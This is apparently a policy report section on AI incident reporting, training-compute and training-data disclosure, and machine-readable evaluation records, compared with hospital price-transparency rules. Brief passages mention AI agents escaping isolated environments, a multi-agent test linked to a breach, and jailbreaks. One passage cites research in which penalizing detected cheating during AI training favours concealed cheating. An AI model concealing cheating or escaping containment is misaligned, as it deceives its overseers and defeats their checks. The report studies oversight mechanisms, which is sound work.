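Several proposed reforms would produce many more reports. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The October guidance is narrower, requiring a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A developer running thousands of agents might have hundreds of events a year that fit the EU definition.

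Arnold and Llerena would drop the injury requirement for the gravest events, such as model theft and loss of control. They would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure, rather than on contested concepts like deception. This test would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it is harder to automate than a trigger like airbag deployment because two companies may disagree about what was unexpected. A regulator could combine the approaches by listing a few observable triggers, such as an agent reaching the internet from an isolated environment, and adding a general category for unexpected events.

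The case for structure depends heavily on which of these reforms lawmakers adopt. Under the current state laws, an official may receive a few reports a year, or none, and can read them all, so a detailed schema would mainly serve as a checklist. With hundreds of near misses, nobody could spot a recurring weakness by reading narratives one at a time. Fields for the safeguard that failed and the method of detection would then become valuable. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could aggregate and anonymize, to reduce the work of reporting. A quarterly table with one row per near miss would suit this well, with a full narrative only for the serious ones. Aggregated totals would take even less work, but officials couldn't sort them in new ways.

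More reporting also requires companies to be candid. Hoefer points out that an honest account of what engineers knew and when could help a plaintiff as much as a safety researcher. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early and frank reports. Without that protection, lawyers might prefer a form with short fields to a long narrative, because short entries reveal less.

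The federal government is now designing its own reporting process. Merken and Scarcella write that no federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's AI task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force is considering a broader range of events than the October guidance covered, including jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

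If Michael's office designs one form and the three agencies design another, developers could have to describe the same event in two sets of federal terms as well as the states' terms. The agencies' definitions would be a sensible starting point for a shared set, because they already distinguish between control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near misses.

A federal form could also replace the state ones. California and New York may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and Illinois must designate any that qualify. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it doesn't follow that standard, it violates state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against a company that opts in. New York would still receive copies of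 the reports. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own, so a reporting form alone wouldn't qualify.

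## Training-run disclosures as structured data

Most facts about a training run are numbers, dates or names, so they should be easier to record in structured fields than a company's promises or an account of why a test environment failed. But no frontier law requires developers to publish these facts, not even the amount of computing power that triggers the law's duties. Europe requires developers to disclose more, and a separate California law covers training data.

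### What developers must disclose now

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI briefly required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the order left the exact contents and form of the reports open. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on the details in September 2024 but hadn't adopted it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The state laws kept only the 10²⁶ figure, which they use as a trigger.

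In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, offer companies that sign the EU's voluntary code a standard form for this. The *Model Documentation Form* sets a different level of detail for each reader:

| Fact | EU's AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
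|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Computing power | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

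The public gets none of these figures. Even the authorities receive them only after the AI Office requests them and states a legal basis and purpose.

The form also has the Illinois bill's problem with exponents. Its sample figure of 10²⁴ operations comes out of text extraction as 1024.

Developers must publish a separate summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office. This duty applies to models released since August 2, 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

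California's training-data law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers must describe where their data came from, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Several of these items are dates or yes/no answers that would fit into structured fields. But the law sets no template or file format, so a developer can cover them all in a few paragraphs on a web page.

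### Calculating the computing power

Numbers can lose their meaning too. The standard estimate of the computing power needed to train a large language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model makes a prediction using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

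Suppose Example Labs trains a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the legal threshold.

However, many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, which processes each token with only some of the model's parameters. If only 2 × 10¹¹ parameters are active for each token, the estimated training compute falls to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. A field called "parameters" could correctly contain either the total or the active count. Without a definition, a program can't determine whether the frontier laws apply to the model.

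The EU form has a field for total parameters but none for active ones. The AI Office can ask for the computing power directly, but it might want to use the formula to check the developer's answer, as software checks whether a company's accounts add up. For this model, the formula would give a figure five times too high, and an official might suspect an honest developer of underreporting.

"Training tokens" is also ambiguous, because developers sometimes train on the same data repeatedly. One model with 2.6 billion parameters had a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but its developer went through the dataset 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. The formula uses that total, so a program that used the dataset size instead would underestimate the computing power by a factor of 164.

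Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 percent of maximum speed perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25 percent, they perform about 9.6 × 10²⁵, and the model stays under the threshold. The form has an entry for hardware days but no separate one for this percentage, though a developer could give it in the box on methods.

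The EU accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶, that margin runs from 8.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁶, so a reasonable estimate can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the American threshold. The file therefore needs to include the margin with the estimate.

The total also depends on which training counts. Suppose the original run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs), which the state laws also count, took another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If the developer entered only the original run under "training_compute", the figure would be accurate for that run but would wrongly place the model below the threshold. The entry also needs a date, because a developer can keep training a model after release.

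The EU counts some computing power that the state laws don't mention. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, for example, the EU includes the computing power used to generate it, even for samples the developer discarded. The same model could have a larger total under the EU's rules than under Illinois law.

A usable record would need at least these fields:

| Field | What its definition must settle |
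|---|---|
| total_parameters, active_parameters | Which parameters the model uses for each token |
| dataset_tokens, processed_tokens | Whether repeated passes count |
| training_operations | The number, in a form like 1.1e26 |
| stages_included | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| counting_rule | Which law's method the developer followed |
| estimation_method, error_margin | How the developer got the number, and how far off it could be |
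| as_of_date | When the developer last updated the total |

One number needs more definitions than most people would expect, but engineers could agree on an answer for every row, which isn't true of terms like "meaningful help" in a risk assessment. With these definitions, a computing-power record could meet even the strong reading of the Act's standard.

### The EU's template for training content

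Data sources are harder to describe than computing power. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) mixes fields with prose:

| Topic | Fields | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data, such as text or video | The kinds of content |
| Public datasets | Yes or no; a name and link for each large dataset | The smaller datasets |
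| Private datasets | Yes or no; type of data | Unlicensed datasets that aren't publicly known |
| Web crawling | Names of the crawlers, months of collection, a list of websites | How the crawlers behave, and what they collected |
| User data | Yes or no, for chats with the model and for other products | The products involved |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no; names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | Other models used |
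| Legal safeguards | Whether the developer signed the code of practice | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The list of websites is the most useful part for a program. It must cover the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content, though small companies may provide a shorter list. Developers may supply the list as a downloadable file. A newspaper could search every developer's list for its own domain in seconds.

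Lawmakers deliberately chose prose for the training-data summary. The AI Act's preamble says the template should let developers provide the summary "in narrative form". Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the same Act requires machine-readable markings on AI-generated images, video and audio. Lawmakers evidently expected people, rather than software, to read the training-data summaries.

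The size ranges meet the strong reading in form but give little information. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so one model in the middle range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the top range alongside SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The yes/no answers have a similar weakness, since a company that licensed one small dataset gives the same answer as one that licensed nearly everything.

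### What developers have filed

Large developers were slow to use the template. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, in the documents accompanying their models. The following month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found just four summaries, all from smaller organizations, and a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

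The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps a running count called *GPAI Training Transparency*. It now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. The lab has graded most of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's get C+ and D+, and most of Anthropic's get C and D+. The best grades go to small, open developers such as Pleias.

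These grades involve a good deal of judgement. Blankvoort and colleagues built the method from 242 checks, chose each one's weight, and counted optional information as required. A low grade therefore doesn't prove that a company broke the law. A company that trains only on licensed data can also score well partly because the template requires little detail about such data.

A stricter form would have prevented some of the faults they found. In its document on Phi-4, Microsoft answered the question of whether it had trained the model on public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which a yes/no field would have rejected. SmolLM3's summary left out the field for synthetic data from models on the market and put the answer in the next field, which is for models that aren't. Blankvoort and colleagues say the template's narrative structure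 made it hard to assess summaries consistently, and they recommend more structured questions and a central portal with an online form.

The file formats vary as much as the answers. When Maynard tried to build a dataset from 11 models' summaries in mid-2026, the summaries included ordinary PDFs, PDFs with form fields, a Markdown text file, and an interactive web page whose answers Maynard had to extract from the source code. The Commission supplied common questions but no common file format, so someone still had to collect and convert the answers by hand.

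But a better format can't make a company disclose anything. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, though the template has a field for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which of its dated versions. Google covered whole families of models in one document. A structured file would make blank fields obvious, and a required version number would identify the Common Crawl data used. The AI Office would still have to enforce the rules.

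### Trade secrets and ranges

Developers mainly object that training details are trade secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that information about its datasets is valuable because it isn't public (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The judge found the trade-secret argument too abstract at that stage but saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*).

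The objection is mostly about content, since publishing a secret reveals it whether it appears in a paragraph or a spreadsheet. Exact numbers do create one extra risk, because competitors can rearrange the formula for computing power to calculate a figure the company never published. If Example Labs published its total operations and active parameters, a competitor could divide the operations by six times the parameters to learn roughly how many tokens it had used.

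The usual compromise is to publish ranges or categories. AB 2013 lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges, and the Commission's template leaves out the exact mix of sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise sizes and composition that the group had proposed. Kolt and colleagues suggest instead that only government receive details of training runs, while other developers and independent experts receive the information about risks. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping such details private, but the EU form takes a similar approach.

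Ranges can work well if their boundaries match the decisions that depend on them. For the frontier laws, a public field could state whether a model used more than 10²⁶ operations, under a named counting rule. That would reveal very little to competitors while giving everyone else the information that matters most to them. The order of magnitude on the EU form nearly provides this information, but the form doesn't specify a rounding rule. A developer that rounds to the nearest power of ten would report 6 × 10²⁵ as 10²⁶, while one that rounds down would report it as 10²⁵.

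Training-run disclosures fit the Act's standard better than safety frameworks or incident reports do, because their most important facts are quantities, dates and named sources. A developer can usually preserve the meaning of these facts by defining each field and stating its uncertainty. The most important passages in a framework are conditional promises, and those in an incident report are explanations that may change as the investigation continues. Descriptions of how a company filtered its data or respected opt-outs are more like the passages in a framework and would need labeled blocks of text.

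## Whether machine-readable summaries make developers' claims easier to verify

The machine-readable clauses in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act give a purpose for the format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but they don't explain how a file format would help anyone verify a claim. The argument presumably runs like this:

1. The summaries contain claims that somebody could check.
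2. A common format lets outsiders collect the claims and compare them.
3. Comparing them exposes gaps and contradictions.
4. Somebody acts on what the comparison exposes.

American hospitals have had to publish machine-readable price files since 2021, and their record is probably the best evidence of what a format rule can achieve.

### Which claims anyone can check

Suppose Example Labs turned its sentence about hacking exercises into a fuller record:

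| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| evaluation_name | Example Labs Hacking Exercises, version 2 |
| model_version | Tested: February 20 version; released: March 9 version |
| conditions | Safety filters off; testers gave hints in 3 of the 12 completed exercises |
| score | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| uncertainty | 18% to 45% |
| threshold | 40% |
| evaluator | The company's own staff |
| conclusion | Below threshold |

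The uncertainty entry is a 95 percent confidence interval. With only 40 exercises, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 18 to 45 percent could plausibly have completed 12.

A simple program could find two problems here without access to the model. The score is below the company's threshold, but the interval extends above it, so this test alone can't show that the model is below the threshold. The company also tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. In a system card, these facts might be many pages apart.

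Most people, though, want to verify whether the model is safe, and no field can contain that. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a safety claim is partly a value judgement, because the company asserts that a model is "safe enough" and not merely that it got a certain score. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether 40 percent is the right threshold.

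They could still use the record to see which threshold the company used and how close the model came to it. But the record is useful only for conclusions that rest on measurements. If Example Labs had instead decided that the model was safe after a discussion among its experts, most of its fields would be empty.

### Standards for reporting test results

Researchers have already worked out much of what such a record should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, then proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria, written as questions, include how many items the test has, which safeguards were active, how well people did on the same test, and what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

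STREAM's three-page template for developers is a checklist for written reports, not a data format. STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test well. The first version doesn't cover red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, or trials of how much a model helps human users, though developers rely on both for their risk assessments.

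*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a schema that is the closest thing to a data format. Each record is a JSON file that covers who ran the test, the model version, how they accessed the model, the settings, and what the score means. One field records whether a lower score is better, because 0.31 is a good result on a test of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test. An optional second file holds the model's answer to each question. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had arrived in 31 different formats.

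Many of the fields in these records are empty. Averaged across the 31 formats, 100 percent of records included the model's name and 77 percent identified what the score measured. But only 30 percent gave the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate, and 23 percent gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

Judging by older ones, developers' own documents wouldn't fill the gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria, which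 included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

These were among the most detailed reports of their time, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed and have released several generations of models since. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving.

More recently, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined the Every Eval Ever records with other sources and checked whether each result included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. At least one setting was missing from 96.5 percent of results. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside group had reported a score. On average, the outside groups had filled in 16.6 percent of the basic fields and the developers 0.0 percent. Most of these are ordinary benchmarks, not tests for catastrophic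 risks, and some of the missing settings may be in documents that the collection doesn't draw on. Even so, a developer that converted its published results into this schema today would probably leave a lot of it blank.

Neither clause would fix this, because neither requires a shared schema. Software can translate between formats, and Batzner and colleagues provide converters for three widely used testing tools, but a converter can't supply a setting that nobody recorded.

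Because there are only a handful of large frontier developers, people can read the reports without machine-readable summaries, but this is slow, as it was for safety frameworks. Reed and colleagues covered only three reports and one kind of risk, and they usually had two people judge each test separately before all three reviewers met to settle disagreements.

### What a comparison can expose

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work, can mislead readers when the answer format is missing. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version in which each question has a single correct answer. When the test's creators ran both models on the version they recommend, which requires identifying every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35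 percent. The creators published their recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. A field for the answer format would still have helped readers avoid comparing OpenAI's 59 percent with later scores.

Omissions in a report can matter as much as contradictions. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Reports from two other companies included human scores, so a program comparing all three reports would have flagged the omission.

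Storing individual answers also helps people verify claims. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with official records. For one benchmark, the official records of a family of models contained blank answers, which had scored zero, but the same models gave real answers in the rerun. The average scores alone wouldn't have shown that the answers were blank.

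However, most claims can't be compared with another party's results. Reuel and colleagues found that for 98.2 percent of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where different organizations had measured the same thing, the scores in 94 of 181 sets differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent limit. These disagreements don't show who was wrong, because different settings can explain them. In an older case, the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on one well-known test because two groups had used different testing software.

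Publishing a test result in a machine-readable format doesn't give readers a second measurement to check it against. Many safety tests are private, so outsiders can't run them, and a developer may test a version of the model that nobody else can use. For those tests, readers can check only whether a company's claims agree with one another and with what it said about its last model.

### Hospital files that met the format

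At first, the hospital price rule had the same weakness as the Illinois clause. From January 2021, hospitals had to post their prices in a machine-readable file, but the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) didn't require a standard template until July 2024. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, drew on interviews with 16 organizations representing insurers, researchers and other users. They said inconsistent formats, complex pricing and apparent errors had prevented large-scale, systematic use of the data.

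*One-Tenth of the Top 50 Pediatric Orthopedic Hospitals Provide Compliant Price Transparency* reports that 40 of 50 leading children's orthopedic hospitals had a downloadable price file. Sixteen of those files were unusable because the text was hard to read, the prices had no labels, or the file was so large that it froze the computer.

Estimates of how many hospitals comply vary widely. CMS's figures come from the American Hospital Association. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a price-transparency advocacy group, reviews 2,000 hospitals at a time, and its counts for 2024 appear in Hospital Management, a trade publication. The newest estimates are in the group's *Eighth Hospital Price Transparency Compliance Report* (2026) and a press release from the analytics firm Trilliant Health (2026).

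| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share of hospitals or files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 2021 | Compliance with both parts of the rule | 27% |
| CMS | 2022 | The same | 70% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | February 2024 | Full compliance, by the group's own test | 34.5% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | November 2024 | The same | 21.1% |
| PatientRightsAdvocate.org | September 2026 | The same | 49.4% |
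| Trilliant Health | July 2026 | Files that match CMS's current schema | 90.3% |

*Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule*, a federal audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that 46 percent of 5,879 hospitals broke the rule. The estimate came from a sample of 100 hospitals, 34 of which did not meet the requirements for the machine-readable file.

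The two counts from 2026 are the most useful for judging a format rule. Nine in ten files had the right structure, but only about half of hospitals passed the campaigners' compliance test. Only 18 percent gave prices in dollars for at least half of their items and services, according to the group's *Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule*.

Many hospitals posted formulas or percentages where readers expected a price. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that a September 2025 review found three-quarters of hospitals had posted formulas that only a contract expert could interpret. Half had posted formulas that nobody could calculate because they were ambiguous or lacked information. By then the template had been mandatory for more than a year, and 43 percent of hospitals were posting fewer prices than in November 2024.

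Hospitals have a reasonable answer to this. *Setting the Record Straight*, by Cleverley + Associates, a consultancy to health care providers, argues that the campaigners misunderstand how hospitals are paid, since some contracts with insurers set a formula rather than a dollar amount. The American Hospital Association's *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026) adds that the files don't contain the rules insurers apply to a listed rate to calculate the actual payment.

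If the hospitals are right, the formulas are honest entries, but most readers still can't learn from the files what a service costs. An AI developer could similarly enter "see framework, section 4" as its threshold, and a program that checks the file's structure would accept it.

Heavy penalties don't solve this problem either. Under a separate rule, insurers must publish price files or can owe $100 per enrollee for each day they don't. Nearly all therefore take part, according to *Understanding health care price variation*, but researchers have struggled to combine the data, partly because insurers obscured it. On October 5, 2026, the government issued a new rule for insurers. It cuts "ghost rates" (prices for services a provider doesn't perform) and makes executives vouch for the data, according to *CMS finalizes price transparency overhaul for payers* (Emerson, 2026).

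### Who used the prices

President Trump promised in 2019 that patients would be able to compare prices online. The main users of the price data have been insurers and hospitals, which use it to negotiate with each other, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Required Hospitals To Post Their Prices for Patients*. Zack Cooper, a health economist at Yale, told the outlet that there was "no evidence that patients use this information".

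There is a little evidence from hospital price disclosure. Yaraghi and Pan (2025), in *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help*, compared Florida hospitals that obeyed the rule with those that didn't. Patients paying for planned treatment themselves became more likely to choose hospitals that published prices, and those hospitals simplified their pricing for these patients. Insured and emergency patients didn't change their behavior.

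Negotiated prices may also have moved. *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care* (2026) covers 228 hospitals from December 2021 to June 2024. For each 10-percentage-point increase in disclosure for a billing code, the annual change in its inflation-adjusted price was 0.82 percentage points lower. Turquoise Health, which sells price data, found in *Is price transparency helping?* that high prices fell 6.3 percent a year over the same period while low prices rose 3.4 percent. Unusually high and low prices tend to drift toward the middle anyway, so disclosure may not be the cause. But both studies would have been hard to do before hospitals published their prices.

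Enforcement seems to have mattered more than format for hospitals' compliance with price transparency rules. CMS began 1,287 enforcement actions from 2021 through 2023, two-thirds of them in the last year, but fined only 14 hospitals. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *More than half of hospitals still not fully compliant with price transparency* that PatientRightsAdvocate.org credits this year's record compliance to stronger enforcement by CMS. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also warned two dozen hospital systems that incomplete or misleading prices could violate consumer protection law, according to Hughes (2026) in *FTC escalates price transparency crackdown with warning letters to hospitals*.

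Insurers study hospital prices because they can save money by doing so. Business customers have a weaker reason to study an AI developer's tests for biological risks, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. That leaves researchers, journalists, competitors and officials to check the developer's claims, and in Illinois only the Attorney General can sue.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Officials could prove more easily that a number in a defined field is wrong than that a vague sentence is, but they would still have to show that the company knew it was wrong.

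### Audits and redactions

Machine-readable summaries contain only what the company chose to report, which is the most serious objection to relying on them. If Example Labs made up its score of 12, or its staff quietly repeated the exercises until the model did badly, the record would look the same. Verifying the score requires the test logs and perhaps access to the model.

Under the bill, an auditor would check each year whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor would have access to staff, systems, records and unredacted documents, although the developer could forbid copying or note-taking. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

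But a yearly audit may come months after a company releases a model, while the transparency report is due by the day of release. The audit also concerns compliance with the framework, so an auditor might never check the individual scores the company published.

Audits and structured summaries would work better together. CMS told GAO that it lacked the resources to check every hospital's data, and GAO suggested checking a sample chosen at random or by risk. An AI auditor could do the same by picking 20 entries from a developer's data file and tracing each one to the original logs. This is much easier if every entry has an identifier and names the exact model version. Knowing that any entry might be checked should make the developer more careful with all of them.

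Redactions can also leave the most important fields blank. A company might reasonably withhold a biological test's questions, or how its testers got around a safeguard. Readers would get the justification that the laws require, but not the details. Under the bill, a developer that first released a model confidentially for security reasons could also postpone the whole report until it released the model without those restrictions.

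McCaslin and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. In a data file, each withheld entry could say why it was withheld, who checked it and what they confirmed. Companies can often redact less, too. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the pathogen's name from a sample question and publishing the rest.

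### Costs, penalties and outdated fields

The American Hospital Association says the price files impose a significant burden on hospitals without a matching benefit for patients or researchers. The burden may also be uneven, since *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* notes that compliance may be worse at hospitals with fewer resources.

This objection is weaker for large frontier developers, which could easily afford costs like those of XBRL tagging. Their testing software already produces logs, which converters can turn into records. Verifying claims by repeating tests would cost far more. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the expensive ones that involve agents.

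Penalties could encourage concealment. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI training to show that penalizing detected cheating can favor concealed cheating if concealment is less of a burden than the penalty it avoids. The model describes AI systems, not companies, so it offers only an analogy.

A developer could avoid reporting worrying test results without lying. The frontier laws don't fine developers for such results, but the results can trigger expensive safeguards or put off customers. The easiest way to avoid them is to test less, or to test the model only with its safeguards on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. More detailed reporting could strengthen the temptation to do this, because it gives developers more results to worry about.

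A schema can make some omissions visible. It could require an entry for every risk in the company's framework, with "not tested" as a permitted value, and a separate entry for whether safeguards were on.

The Evaluation Cards website shows readers which details are missing but assigns no grades, and developers have had little reason to respond. They would have more reason to fill in required fields if leaving one empty without explanation counted as a violation.

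Fixed fields also go out of date. Every Eval Ever works best for text tests of a single model and only partly supports tests in which several models work together. EvalEval's *Review summary* includes a reviewer's question about whether an early version covered systems that pass tasks between models, and the reply was that support would come later. By July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were coordinating through a message board during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to Hochberg. A form with a single field for the model would have described that test poorly.

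Version numbers solve part of this problem. New versions of Every Eval Ever add fields without rewriting old records, so a program can identify which definitions applied to each record. General fields, such as those for conditions and uncertainty, should also stay useful longer than fields for specific benchmarks, because a benchmark stops being informative once every model scores near the top.

Frequent changes also cause problems. CMS's *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026) lists new fields for payment amounts, a new identifier for each hospital and new attestation rules, all from January 2026, less than two years after the first template. The American Hospital Association complains that regular updates make it hard for people to learn from the data.

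### Who would maintain the schema

EvalEval, the research coalition behind Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards, already has a working process in which anyone can propose a change, the community reviews it, and core maintainers decide contested cases. Nobody can alter an accepted record, so corrections appear separately and the history stays visible. However, volunteers have no duty to keep the project going, and its contributors include employees of Meta and IBM, which develop AI models. STREAM's researchers know more about dangerous capabilities, but their published checklist covers one kind of risk and would need to be extended.

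If the FRONTIER Act passed, the Commerce Department would have the clearest authority to set formats, because the Under Secretary could do so by regulation. The department could adopt a numbered version of the EvalEval schema, add STREAM's questions about thresholds and human performance, and update the result on a fixed schedule, perhaps yearly. That would separate the technical work from the legal decision about which version applies. The department would also have to check the contents of summaries as well as their structure. CMS began piloting additional automated checks of contents only after GAO criticized it.

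In Illinois, unless the Attorney General recommends a schema, each developer will have to pick its own format from January 1, 2027, much as hospitals did in 2021.
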